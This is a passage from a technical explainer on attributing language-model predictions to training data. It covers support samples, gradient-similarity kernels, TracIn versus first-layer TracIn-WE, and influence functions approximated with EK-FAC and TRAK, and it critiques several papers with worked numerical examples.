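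For the full model, random removal beats soft removal by 0.22, and hard removal is by far the worst. Li and colleagues conclude that samples outside the support group help the model learn its hidden states, and that a small number of them prevents overfitting to the support samples.

Another effect could produce part of the same pattern. Suppose "of" follows the words "in the middle" nine times out of ten, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. Hard removal deletes the nine samples with "of" because they are well predicted, and keeps only the tenth, which has some other next token. In the filtered data, "of" never follows "in the middle", so a model trained on it learns to give a low probability to the most common continuation. It does badly on ordinary text because the filtering has changed which tokens follow which prefixes.

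The counts of support samples fit this explanation well. After hard removal and full training, 2.36 million of the original 2.37 million samples are support samples. The new model gives a probability of 0.1 or less to nearly all of the 1.08 million samples that the original model predicted well. It also fails on 1.28 million of the 1.29 million samples it trained on. The new model looks more like one that could not learn from its training data than one that overfitted it.

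The changed frequencies probably don't explain the whole effect, though. Soft removal also distorts them, since it drops more of the easy continuations, yet it raises the loss by only 0.05 when the hidden states stay the same. Giving each sample that survives soft removal a weight inversely proportional to its chance of survival could separate the two explanations, because it would restore the original frequencies on average. If soft removal still did worse than random removal in the full model, the case for a special role in learning hidden states would be much stronger.

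### Probing the layers

Li and colleagues also studied the role of the well-predicted samples, those that are not support samples, inside the network. They trained a new set of output weights on the hidden states of each of the model's 12 layers, using the usual next-token loss, and counted the well-predicted samples at each layer. The count stays low and fairly stable in the first layers, jumps between the fifth and the sixth, and then keeps growing towards the top. The first layer's hidden states are enough to predict some numbers correctly, while many punctuation marks appear in the count at the sixth layer.

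The growing count is weak evidence for the researchers' claim that samples outside the support group contribute to the intermediate representations. A sample leaves the support group as soon as the new output weights give its next token a probability above 0.1. The count at a layer therefore measures how well that layer's hidden states predict the next token, and it would rise in any model whose predictions improve with depth. It does not identify the samples whose gradients shaped the layer during training.

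The paper's results for "memorised" samples have the same limitation. In earlier research that the paper cites, a sample counts as memorised if the model's most likely next token is correct. Li and colleagues add a minimum probability, and prove that if this minimum is at least 0.5, no memorised sample can be a support sample. The number of memorised samples also grows with depth, as expected of a count of correct predictions. The researchers suggest reversing the usual picture and treating support samples as the ones stored in the weights for later use. That follows if storage means having a large term in the sum for the output weights, but not if it means being able to reproduce a text, since the model gives the next token of a support sample a probability of at most 0.1.

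### Is being a support sample intrinsic?

Li and colleagues argue that, for a given dataset and model configuration, being a support sample is an intrinsic property that can be predicted before training begins. The first of their two pieces of evidence is the loss on the original support samples after retraining.

A model trained only on the support samples has a loss of 6.43 on them. A model trained on random samples from the full dataset has a lower loss on them, 6.17, even though it trained on only about 54 percent of them. The well-predicted samples in its training data therefore more than made up for the missing support samples. The researchers instead treat the two losses as almost the same, and conclude that other samples do little to help a model fit the support samples.

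The original model, which trained on everything, has a loss of 5.30 on the same samples. The paper sets this figure aside because the training sets differ in size. But the only extra samples in the full set are the well-predicted ones, and adding them lowered the loss on the support samples by 1.13. Some of that improvement may come from having more text, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that well-predicted samples have limited influence.

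The second piece of evidence comes from classifiers that predict whether a sample will be a support sample. Li and colleagues labelled every sample using the finished language model, then trained small classifiers on 1.90 million samples and tested them on 0.24 million others. The classifiers received features computed at different stages of the language model's training, including initialization, when all its parameters were still random. The three kinds of feature were the last hidden state (768 entries), the hidden states of all layers together (9,984 entries), and the gradient of the actual next token's probability, compressed to 4,096 numbers by a random projection.

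A small neural network reached about 80 percent accuracy with gradient features from the untrained model, compared with 54 percent for always guessing "support sample". Features from the fully trained model raised the accuracy to only 85 percent. Accuracy was much lower with hidden states, at most about 65 percent for the last layer and 66 percent for all layers together.

The gap between 80 and 65 percent may exist because the hidden state depends only on the prefix, while the gradient also depends on the next token. For example, two samples may share the prefix "After moving to France, she settled in" but continue with "Paris" and "Lyon". Their hidden states are identical, so a classifier that uses only the hidden state can't distinguish them, even if only one is a support sample.

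The formula for the output weights shows how directly the gradient reveals the next token. If y is the actual next token, then

gradient of p(y|x) with respect to θ_v = p(y|x) × α_v × φ(x)

where α_v is the sample's error coefficient for token v. An untrained GPT-2 gives every token a probability of roughly 1/50,257. The coefficient for the actual next token is then almost 1, and the coefficient for any other token is close to −0.00002. Nearly the whole gradient with respect to the output weights is therefore in the entries that belong to the next token. Two samples with different next tokens have almost nothing in common in this part of the gradient, while two with the same next token overlap as far as their hidden states do. A random projection roughly preserves such overlaps.

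Privacy research has used the same fact. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that anyone who sees the gradient of a single training example can determine its correct label, because the part of the gradient for the correct class has the opposite sign to all the others at any stage of training. The method recovered every label in tests on three image datasets with randomly initialised networks. It needs the uncompressed gradient, so it does not work directly on the 4,096 projected numbers, but a classifier trained on 1.90 million labelled samples could learn to recognise many common tokens from those numbers.

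The next token alone is a good predictor of whether a sample is a support sample. Given the shares for verbs and punctuation marks, guessing "support sample" whenever the next token is a verb is right 86 percent of the time, and guessing the opposite whenever it is a punctuation mark is right 80 percent of the time. Both rules do at least as well on these groups as the classifier does on average, without using the prefix. A fair test would compare the classifier with a lookup table that holds the majority status of each next token in the 1.90 million labelled samples. A second table could also use the last token of the prefix. The paper reports no such control, so token identity or rarity may explain most of the gradient features' advantage.

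Predicting support samples "without training" also needs some qualification, because the labels come from a fully trained language model. Applying the method to a new dataset would still require labels from some source. A random split would also make the task easier, because WikiText articles repeat names and phrases. Of the 68 occurrences of "Plunketts", for example, most would land in the classifier's training data and a few in its test data. The paper gives the proportions of the split but does not specify whether articles were kept whole.

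Once the model is fixed, the boundary between the two groups is exact, because the probability of the next token is either at most 0.1 or above it. Li and colleagues suggest that the classifier stays at 85 percent, even with features from the trained model, because this boundary is unclear. The remaining errors must instead come from the compression, the small classifier and samples close to the threshold.

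Still, the difficulty of a sample seems reproducible. In the five runs by Chang and colleagues, which differed in starting parameters and data order, the final losses of individual tokens had an average correlation of 0.98 between runs. This supports a weaker version of the claim, that difficulty depends much more on the text and the dataset than on chance.

Whether a sample is a support sample depends heavily on the dataset, though. The hard-removal experiment turned more than a million well-predicted samples into support samples just by changing what else was in the training data. In training runs on subsets of WikiText-103, a larger collection with 117 million samples, the proportion of support samples fell as the subsets grew. "Burnetts" would probably stop being a support sample if it occurred 68 times. The word "intrinsic" is therefore misleading, because a few dozen extra sentences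 could change whether a sample is a support sample.

### Earlier measures of difficulty

Researchers were scoring examples by difficulty before the term "support sample" existed, mostly to find data they could leave out. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counted how often a classifier gets an example right and later gets it wrong again. Dropping a large fraction of the data based on these counts did not reduce accuracy. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) used the length of an example's gradient and a simpler score, the length of its vector of error coefficients, both averaged over several training runs. The simpler score separates cases that the 0.9 threshold treats alike. In the Paris example, Sample B, where the model was confident of a wrong city, would score 1.30. Sample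 A would score about 1.0 if the model spread the remaining probability evenly over ten cities.

Paul and colleagues used the error score to discard the easier half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when they kept only a small set of the hardest images, perhaps because this left out whole groups of ordinary images. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that, in its theoretical setting, it is best to keep hard examples when there are many examples per input dimension and easy ones when there are few. WikiText-2 has about 3,000 samples for each entry of GPT-2's hidden state, but hard removal still did worse than random removal. The theorem may not carry over to text, where several next tokens can be correct after the same prefix.

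An untrained network does not provide a useful difficulty score by itself. An early version of the paper by Paul and colleagues reported that gradient length at initialisation could identify important images. Kirsch (2023) found in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* that this measure did no better than random selection, and traced the original result to a software bug that had loaded trained parameters instead of the initial ones. The 80 percent accuracy on WikiText-2 is consistent with this finding, since that classifier used the whole projected gradient and 1.90 million labels, but the finding suggests that much of the classifier's information came from the labels.

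The various scores mostly agree. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, compared many of them on CIFAR-10 and found that a single underlying factor explains most of the variation. But the scores were noisy. When the researchers split the images into an easier and a harder half using scores averaged over five training runs, then repeated the split with another five runs, 5 to 20 percent of the images changed halves. Li and colleagues took their labels from a single model, so some samples near the threshold would probably get a different label in a second run.

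Difficulty is also only loosely related to how much an example moves a model during training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far each 2,048-token training sequence moved a model with 1.4 billion parameters towards its final parameters. On the study's normalised scale, the hardest fifth of the sequences accounted for about 20 percent of the total early and late in training, the share expected if difficulty made no difference, and only about 25 percent in the middle.

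## Similarity: from a global score to a score for one prediction

A sample's error coefficient for a token is the same for every query. To turn it into a score for one prediction, take the inner product (the operation that gives a logit) of the formula for the output weights with the query's hidden state. With x′ for the query's prefix, this gives

logit of v after x′ = (1/2Nλ) Σ_i α_i × (φ(x_i) · φ(x′))

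Each sample's contribution to the logit is its error coefficient times the inner product of its hidden state with the query's. As Yeh and colleagues note, a contribution can be large only if both factors are large.

### The Paris samples and one query

Suppose the query is the word "Paris" after "The capital city of France is". To keep the numbers simple, let every hidden state have length 1, so a similarity of 1 means two hidden states are identical.

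| Sample | α for "Paris" | Similarity to the query | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The two sides signed the treaty in" Paris | +0.95 | 0.5 | +0.475 |
| B: "After moving to France, she settled in" Lyon | −0.92 | 0.8 | −0.736 |
| C: "The capital of France is" Paris | +0.02 | 1.0 | +0.020 |
| Total, before scaling | | | −0.241 |

A has the largest coefficient and C is the most similar to the query, but B makes the largest contribution. Together, the three samples lower the logit of "Paris". The model still outputs "Paris" because of the rest of its training data, which can include many samples with small contributions like C's.

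B also affects the choice between the two cities more than it affects one logit alone. Its coefficient for "Lyon" is at least +0.92, so it raises that logit by at least 0.736. In total, it moves the gap between the two logits by at least 1.47 in favor of "Lyon".

In practice, hidden states differ in norm, and a sample whose hidden state has a large norm generally has larger inner products with queries. The inner product therefore partly reflects that norm rather than the sample's similarity to a particular query.

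### Which scores have this form

Tsai and colleagues approached the formula from the other direction. They listed requirements for a score, called axioms, and asked which scores satisfy them. Their theorem gives a single form:

score of example i for query x = α_i × K(x_i, x)

Here α_i is the global importance, and K is a kernel, a symmetric measure of similarity that equals an inner product of two feature vectors. The theorem uses five axioms:

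- Continuity: a tiny change to the query changes the scores only slightly.
- Self-explanation: an example with no effect on the model's output for itself has no effect on any other output.
- Symmetric zero: if two examples each affect themselves, and the first has no effect on the second, then the second has no effect on the first.
- Symmetric cycle: multiplying the scores around a loop of training examples gives the same product in both directions.
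- Irreducibility: if a square table holds the scores of some training examples for one another, its determinant is never negative.

A sixth axiom, efficiency, requires the scores of all training examples to add up to the model's output. The product form does not depend on this axiom. Some models cannot satisfy it exactly with a given kernel, and then Tsai and colleagues look for the closest fit.

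If scores have the product form, the score of i for j is α_i K and the score of j for i is α_j K, with the same K because the kernel is symmetric. Their ratio is therefore α_i/α_j. The main step of the proof works backwards from such ratios to the importances. It sets the importance of one reference example to 1 and finds the others by multiplying ratios along a path from example to example. The symmetric cycle axiom guarantees that every path to an example gives it the same importance.

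This makes the cycle axiom the hardest to accept on its own merits. Tsai and colleagues compare it to a conservation law, but it is difficult to see why anyone would insist on it unless they already wanted a product. Continuity is awkward because text changes one token at a time, so the axiom only makes sense for vectors such as hidden states.

A more serious problem is that the irreducibility axiom, taken literally, excludes every inhibitory example. For a group of one, the determinant is the example's score for itself, so the axiom rules out negative self-scores. But sample B lowers the logit of "Paris" after its own prefix, and the theorem's formula allows negative values of α. Applying the determinant condition only to the similarities would fix this, since a kernel always satisfies it.

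The efficiency axiom rules out leave-one-out effects as scores. In the Warsaw example, removing either document lowers the logit by 0.55, so the two effects add up to 1.10, far below the logit of 3.91. Anyone who thinks of a document's importance as the effect of retraining without it therefore has good reason to reject the axiom.

### Three kernels

Let f be the output to explain, such as the logit of one token, and ∇f its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Tsai and colleagues discuss three kernels:

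last-layer kernel: φ(x) · φ(x′)

neural tangent kernel: ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

influence kernel: ∇f(x) · H⁻¹ ∇f(x′)

The last-layer kernel gives the contributions in the Paris table. The neural tangent kernel compares how the two outputs respond to small changes in every parameter, so it also covers the layers below the last. The influence kernel adds a correction for curvature, using the inverse of the Hessian H. For all three kernels, the global importance can be the negative derivative of the training loss with respect to the output. For a next-token logit, this is the error coefficient.

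The kernels also differ when a model has many outputs. A sample's error on "Lyon" cannot affect the logit of "Paris" through the last layer, because the two tokens have separate output weights. It can affect that logit through the lower layers, which the tokens share, so the neural tangent kernel has one number for every pair of tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about 2.5 billion numbers for each pair of prefixes.

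TracIn, which adds up gradient products over several saved checkpoints of a training run, does not quite fit the scheme. The global importance and the kernel both change at each checkpoint, and a sum of their products generally can't be written as a single product of one importance and one kernel. Suppose two samples, D and E, are scored over two checkpoints. D has an error coefficient of 0.8 at both, while E's falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Their similarity is 0.5 at the first checkpoint and −0.5 at the second. D's score for E is then 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, but E's score for D is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which violates the symmetric zero axiom. This case seems reasonable, so it is more a reason to doubt the axiom than to doubt TracIn.

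Tsai and colleagues compared the kernels on small convolutional networks trained to separate two classes of images or texts. For each test input, they removed up to 10 percent of the training data, starting with the examples that had the most negative scores, and retrained the network. If a score is better, removing examples this way should raise the network's output for that input more. They used the same global importance throughout, a sum of the errors made during training.

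On CIFAR-10 images, the average rise was 2.26 with the last-layer kernel, 3.26 with the neural tangent kernel and 3.46 with the influence kernel. The neural tangent kernel also did better than the last-layer kernel on toxic comments (2.08 against 1.34) and news articles (2.56 against 2.14). On handwritten digits, the three kernels gave similar results, and TracIn did better than all of them.

The influence kernel did badly on text, with 0.42 for comments and 0.92 for news. Tsai and colleagues suggest this is because they computed it from only the last layer, to save computation. But the plain last-layer kernel used the same layer and did much better, so the curvature correction, or the way they approximated it, seems to have made the results worse.

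### What a gradient product contains

Many attribution methods compare the loss gradients of a training example and a query. For the output weights, this comparison has a simple formula, because a sample's loss gradient with respect to θ_v is its error coefficient with the sign reversed, times its hidden state. Let p_i be the list of probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and e_{y_i} a list with a 1 for the actual next token and 0 everywhere else. The sample's errors are then the vector p_i − e_{y_i}. Using p′, y′ and φ′ for the query, the inner product of the two gradients is a sum over tokens:

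Σ_v (p_i − e_{y_i})_v × (p′ − e_{y′})_v × (φ_i · φ′)

The hidden states are the same in every term, so their inner product comes out of the sum:

gradient product = (p_i − e_{y_i}) · (p′ − e_{y′}) × (φ_i · φ′)

A positive product means a small training step on the sample would lower the loss on the query. The product's size depends on how wrong the model is about the sample, how wrong it is about the query, whether the two errors involve the same tokens, and how similar the hidden states are.

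In the Paris example, the query has the same hidden state as C, so the model gives "Paris" 0.98 in both cases. Suppose the remaining probability goes to "Lyon" for the query (0.02), C (0.02) and B (0.08), while A's remaining 0.95 is spread evenly over ten other cities. The last two columns below compare two possible continuations of the same prompt.

| Sample | Contribution to the logit of "Paris" | Gradient product, query "Paris" | Gradient product, query "Lyon" |
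|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.475 | +0.0095 | −0.466 |
| B | −0.736 | −0.0294 | +1.443 |
| C | +0.020 | +0.0008 | −0.039 |

With the same prompt and training samples but "Lyon" as the query, every gradient product changes sign and becomes 49 times as large, because the model's error on the query is 0.98 instead of 0.02. Small products can therefore just mean that the model was confident and right, so it makes little sense to compare raw scores between queries.

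Dividing the product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine similarity, which removes this effect and the effect of the size of the sample's own error. For the query "Paris", the cosines are 0.34 for A, −0.80 for B and 1.00 for C. C now ranks first, although it had the smallest product. This ranking may be closer to what someone looking for the source of a fact wants, but the score no longer measures how much a training step on C would change the prediction.

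In practice, the training example's error can dominate the score and make it nearly global, with little change from one query to the next. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) ranked a toxic-comment classifier's training data by last-layer gradient products. On average, 49 of the top 100 examples were also in the top 100 by error alone, and only 22 were in the top 100 by hidden-state similarity. One training comment was among the 20 strongest supporters or the 20 strongest opponents for 39 of 40 test comments.

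### The case for the first layer

Yeh and colleagues argue that late layers are a poor place to compare gradients because the updates from different examples cancel out there. If one example pushes a weight up by 5 and another pushes it down by 5, the weight stays where it was, but both examples get large scores through it. To measure this, they defined a cancellation ratio:

cancellation ratio = total length of the examples' updates / total distance the weights moved

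In a small network that sorted news articles into four categories, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer and 2,966 for the last. For the network's 102 bias parameters, constants that affect nearly every example, it was 16,789. The researchers removed the strongest supporters of each test article and retrained the network. Its score for the correct category fell by 0.077 when they chose the supporters with first-layer gradients, and by 0.016 with last-layer gradients. With gradients from all layers, the score fell by 0.065, so most of the gain came from including the early layers, not from leaving out the late ones.

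The first layer of a language model holds the word embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. A text's gradient is non-zero only for the embeddings of words it contains. The proposed score, TracIn-WE, is therefore a sum over the words that two texts share. Each word contributes the inner product of the two texts' gradients for its embedding.

This method does more than match words, because the gradients pass through all the layers above and so depend on context. For example, Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs that contain the word "not". The gradient similarity for "not" was 0.34 between two pairs that used it to negate a verb and had the same label. It was −0.12 when the labels were opposite, and −0.05 when one of the pairs used "not" in the phrase "not only". Texts with no ordinary words in common can still get a score through the special tokens that mark the start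 and end of every input.

The main tests used BERT, a language model that researchers often fine-tune as a classifier. For toxic comments and news, Yeh and colleagues removed between 10 and 100 supporters of each test text and retrained the model ten times for each number removed. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they removed up to 5,000. The table gives the average change in the model's score for the correct class. More negative numbers are better.

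| Task | Last-layer TracIn | Word matching times error | TracIn-WE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.100 |
| News articles | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.166 |
| Sentence pairs | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.198 |

The sentence-pair result for TracIn-WE uses a faster version that keeps only the ten words with the largest gradients. The middle column replaces hidden-state similarity with TF-IDF, a search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. TF-IDF doesn't use the model at all, yet it beats similarity in the model's last layer on two tasks. It fails on sentence pairs, where a single negation can reverse the answer.

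These results are strong for classifiers but may not carry over to next-token prediction. A two-class model can only err by giving too much probability to one class and too little to the other, so the error vectors of any two examples point in the same or opposite directions. With 50,257 tokens, the errors on two examples can involve entirely different tokens, which makes last-layer gradients much more specific to each example. Yeh and colleagues did not test text generation and warn that their last-layer findings may not hold for it. Standard GPT-2 also shares parameters between its first and last layers.

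### The dispute over cancellation

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute both the cancellation ratio and the choice of layer. They fine-tuned four models, from RoBERTa-Large with 355 million parameters to Mistral 7B, on eight language-understanding tasks with up to 4,500 training examples each. They reversed 20 percent of the labels, scored the training examples with gradients from different parts of each model, removed the lowest-scoring 30 percent and trained again. They repeated every setting with ten random seeds.

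The embeddings again had the lowest cancellation ratios, but the ratio did not predict which layers worked. Its rank correlation with accuracy after filtering was between −0.3 and 0.3, depending on the model and layer. Vitel and Chhabra did not replicate the original ratio exactly, because they computed it at one checkpoint instead of several.

They also give a theoretical counterexample to the general rule that cancellation makes a weight useless. Suppose a mislabelled example and a clean one have gradients of +5 and −5 for some weight. The gradients cancel completely, but they differ by 10, so the weight separates the two examples very well for any query with a sizeable gradient of its own. Including the weight can make the overall scores better or worse, depending on the query, as they acknowledge. The representer theorem also counts against the rule. At a stationary point, the samples'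 gradients must cancel except for the part that balances the penalty, so cancellation is expected in a trained layer.

The results on layers are more favorable to the older paper than the newer paper's title suggests. The table shows win rates for TracIn, or how often a part of the model led to higher accuracy than the alternatives in paired comparisons. The attention layers form four equal groups, from early to late.

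| Source of the gradients | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Attention group 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Attention group 2 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Attention group 3 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Attention group 4 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

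The embeddings rank first only for RoBERTa-Large, but the last layer ranks last or ties for last in every case. The ten-word version of TracIn-WE outscored the full embeddings on the three newer models, with 0.56 on Llama, 0.49 on Qwen and 0.58 on Mistral. The embeddings were also at a disadvantage because Vitel and Chhabra kept them fixed during fine-tuning and computed their gradients only for scoring, so no training example could have influenced the model by changing them.

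Averaging partly explains why the last layer performs poorly. The usual method averages a training example's scores over all validation examples, and the gradient formula implies that the validation examples with the largest errors count the most. Vitel and Chhabra tried a voting scheme instead. Each validation example that the model classifies correctly gives the most votes to its lowest-scoring training example, fewer to the next, and so on. The scheme removes the training examples with the most votes.

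Voting moved last-layer TracIn on Mistral from twelfth place to a tie for first. Accuracy on film-review sentiment rose from 74.1 to 90.3 percent. Removing examples at random gave 80.8 percent. Voting did not help everywhere, and it often made cosine scores worse, but how the scores were combined mattered as much here as the choice of layer.

On Llama, no layer group beat random removal when Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores. Cosine scores with voting beat it when they came from particular modules in the eighth and ninth layers. But the researchers picked those modules by counting how many of the reversed labels each one's scores identified, which someone cleaning real data could not do.

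The two papers also test different things. Yeh and colleagues removed examples to change one prediction, which requires a good per-query score. Vitel and Chhabra filtered the data to improve overall accuracy. Wrong labels tend to produce large errors, so a score can work well for filtering even if its similarity term is poor. Good filtering results are therefore weak evidence that a layer can explain a particular prediction.

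A smaller experiment by Vitel and Chhabra is closer to ordinary language modelling. They fine-tuned Qwen and Mistral to generate text for grammar and mathematics exercises, and checked whether the scores ranked training examples of the same type as the test example above the rest. The first layers did worse than later ones, and results usually dropped again in the last few. The best layers varied with model, dataset and method, but were generally around layers 20 to 24, out of 28 in Qwen and 32 in Mistral. These are much later than the best layers for filtering labels in the same two models.

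## Curvature: estimating the effect of removing an example

A gradient product indicates which way a training step on one example would move the loss on a query. It doesn't measure how far the model's parameters would move if the example were removed, which depends on how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the parameters change. Influence functions account for this by including the curvature of the training loss. Statisticians have used them since the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

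### Deriving the formula

Let R(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, including any penalty, and let θ* be the parameters at its minimum. Now give one training example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L is the loss on a single example. At the new minimum, the gradient is again zero:

∇R(θ_new) + ε∇L(z, θ_new) = 0

The gradient of R was zero at θ*. A short distance Δ away, it is approximately HΔ, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of R. Over that distance the gradient of z hardly changes, so

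HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N. The parameters then move by (1/N)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). Taking the inner product with the gradient of the query's loss gives the estimated change in that loss:

estimated leave-one-out effect = (1/N) × g_query · H⁻¹g_z

A positive score means that the example helps the prediction, as with the leave-one-out effect. Koh and Liang use the opposite sign. They define influence as the effect on the query's loss of adding weight to the example, −g_query · H⁻¹g_z, which is negative for a helpful example. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) flips this sign, so removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model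 Generalization with Influence Functions*, measure the log-probability of the query's text instead of its loss, which also gives helpful examples positive scores.

### Removing one number from a mean

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and four training examples, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², so training sets θ to the mean, which is 3. The second derivative of this loss is 1 everywhere, so H = 1. The gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the influence estimate is that removing 6 changes θ by ¼ × (−3) = −0.75, to 2.25. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives θ = 2.

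The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of all four examples, but removing one also removes a quarter of it. Dividing −0.75 by the remaining three-quarters gives the correct change of −1. For a mean of N numbers, the estimated change is (N − 1)/N of the true change, so the error would be negligible with a million numbers.

Estimating the change in a query's loss adds another approximation. If the query is the number 2, removing 6 lowers its loss from 0.5 to 0, a leave-one-out effect of −0.5. The query's gradient is 3 − 2 = 1, so the estimated effect is −0.75, which would make the loss negative. The formula treats the slope at θ = 3 as constant, but the loss flattens as θ approaches 2.

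The error is larger for the two Warsaw documents from the first section. Each has a gradient of −0.0196, and the total curvature is 0.048, of which each document contributes 0.019 and the penalty 0.010. (The loss in that example is a sum, so the factor 1/N disappears.) The estimated effect of removing one document is −0.0196/0.048, a fall of about 0.40 in the logit of "Warsaw". The true fall is 0.55. So the influence function gives a small score to a document that accounts for 1.96 of the logit, as a counterfactual measure should. But the two estimates add up to a fall of only 0.81, whereas removing both documents actually lowers the logit by 3.91.

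### What dividing by curvature changes

In a model with many parameters, the curvature differs by direction. Suppose it is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the training example and the query both have a gradient of 1 in each. In a plain gradient product, each direction contributes 1. Applying the inverse Hessian divides each contribution by the curvature, so the first direction contributes 0.1 and the second contributes 10. The second contributes more because fewer other examples constrain the parameters along it.

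Koh and Liang illustrate the difference with a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appears to help with a test image of a 7, and every 1 appears to hurt. This happens because pixel values are never negative, so no two images can have a negative inner product. With the inverse Hessian, many of the 7s turn out to be harmful.

Dividing by the curvature fails where the curvature is zero and produces very large scores where it is close to zero. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so that H⁻¹ becomes (H + λI)⁻¹. With λ = 1, the two contributions above become 1/11 = 0.09 and 1/1.1 = 0.91, so the flat direction counts 10 times as much as the steep one instead of 100 times. If λ is very large, the differences in curvature stop mattering and the ranking is the same as for the plain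 gradient product. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses this limit to isolate what the curvature correction contributes.

### Why nobody inverts the Hessian of a language model

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁶ entries, or about 55 petabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it takes on the order of 10²⁴ operations. If the model has not converged, the loss can also have negative curvature in some directions, and then the derivation no longer applies.

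Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix. A program can multiply the Hessian by a given vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, and one of their two methods, known as LiSSA, uses such products to approach H⁻¹v step by step:

r_new = v + (I − H) r_old

With a single parameter, H = 0.5 and v = 1, the procedure gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching the answer of 2. Flat directions take much longer. If H is 0.01, getting within 1 percent of the answer takes more than 450 steps. According to Grosse and colleagues, accurate results often require thousands of steps, and the procedure has to be repeated for every query.

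Most later methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits but treats the logits as linear in the parameters. This rules out negative curvature. It also makes G equal to the average outer product of each gradient with itself, if the next tokens used to compute the gradients are sampled from the model's predictions.

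### Gradient similarity: no curvature at all

Replacing H with the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, turns the influence function back into gradient similarity. Only the gradients then have to be computed, but Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) point out in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that computing one for every training example takes about as much work as one pass of training, which often costs more than a million dollars for a large language model. The gradients are also too big to store. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

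Grosse and colleagues compared the plain gradient product with their curvature-corrected method on a model with 810 million parameters. The top training sequences by gradient product had no noticeable relationship to the queries, whereas those from the corrected method clearly shared words with them. *Under the Influence* (2026), however, includes the identity matrix among three choices of curvature, using the cosine similarity of compressed gradients, and gives reasons to think this choice is better than it looks. The cosine also avoids the plain product's bias toward training examples with large errors.

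### EK-FAC: a compact curvature matrix for each layer

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters by using eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), which approximates G with a matrix that is easy to invert.

The method first ignores all interactions between layers, so each layer has its own curvature matrix. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.36 million weights, so its curvature matrix would still have 5.6 trillion entries. But for one token position, the gradient of the layer's weights is the layer's inputs multiplied by the gradient at its outputs. EK-FAC therefore computes two smaller matrices, one from the inputs and one from the output gradients, with 10 million entries in total.

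Combining separate averages for the inputs and the output gradients is exact only if the two vary independently. Suppose the squared input and the squared output gradient are both 1 on one sample and both 3 on another. The average of their products is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but the product of their averages is 2 × 2 = 4. The older method, K-FAC, would use 4. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions in parameter space but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives 5. To do this, it stores one extra number per weight.

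To score a query, the program expresses the query's gradient in these directions, divides each entry by the measured curvature plus damping, and converts the result back. It then takes the inner product of this corrected gradient with each training sequence's gradient. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. For the layer above, the stored matrices are 5.25 times as large as the layer itself.

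The approximation loses the interactions between layers and any curvature that does not line up with the chosen directions. Grosse and colleagues also computed scores using only the MLP layers, which process each token position separately and hold most of the parameters, and left out the attention layers and embeddings. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested a similar restriction in a tiny language model. Leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523, a noticeable loss, though the paper describes it as acceptable for large models.

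With EK-FAC, the curvature correction takes little compute, but the program still has to compute the gradients of the training data for each new set of queries. Grosse and colleagues reduced this work by compressing the corrected query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory at once. The program then uses each training gradient for all the queries before discarding it. They also tried scoring only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses any influence from texts that are related in meaning but use different words.

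### TRAK: random projection

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) shortens the gradients themselves by multiplying each one by a large matrix of random numbers, which reduces millions or billions of entries to a few thousand. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, so the short vectors can replace the full gradients.

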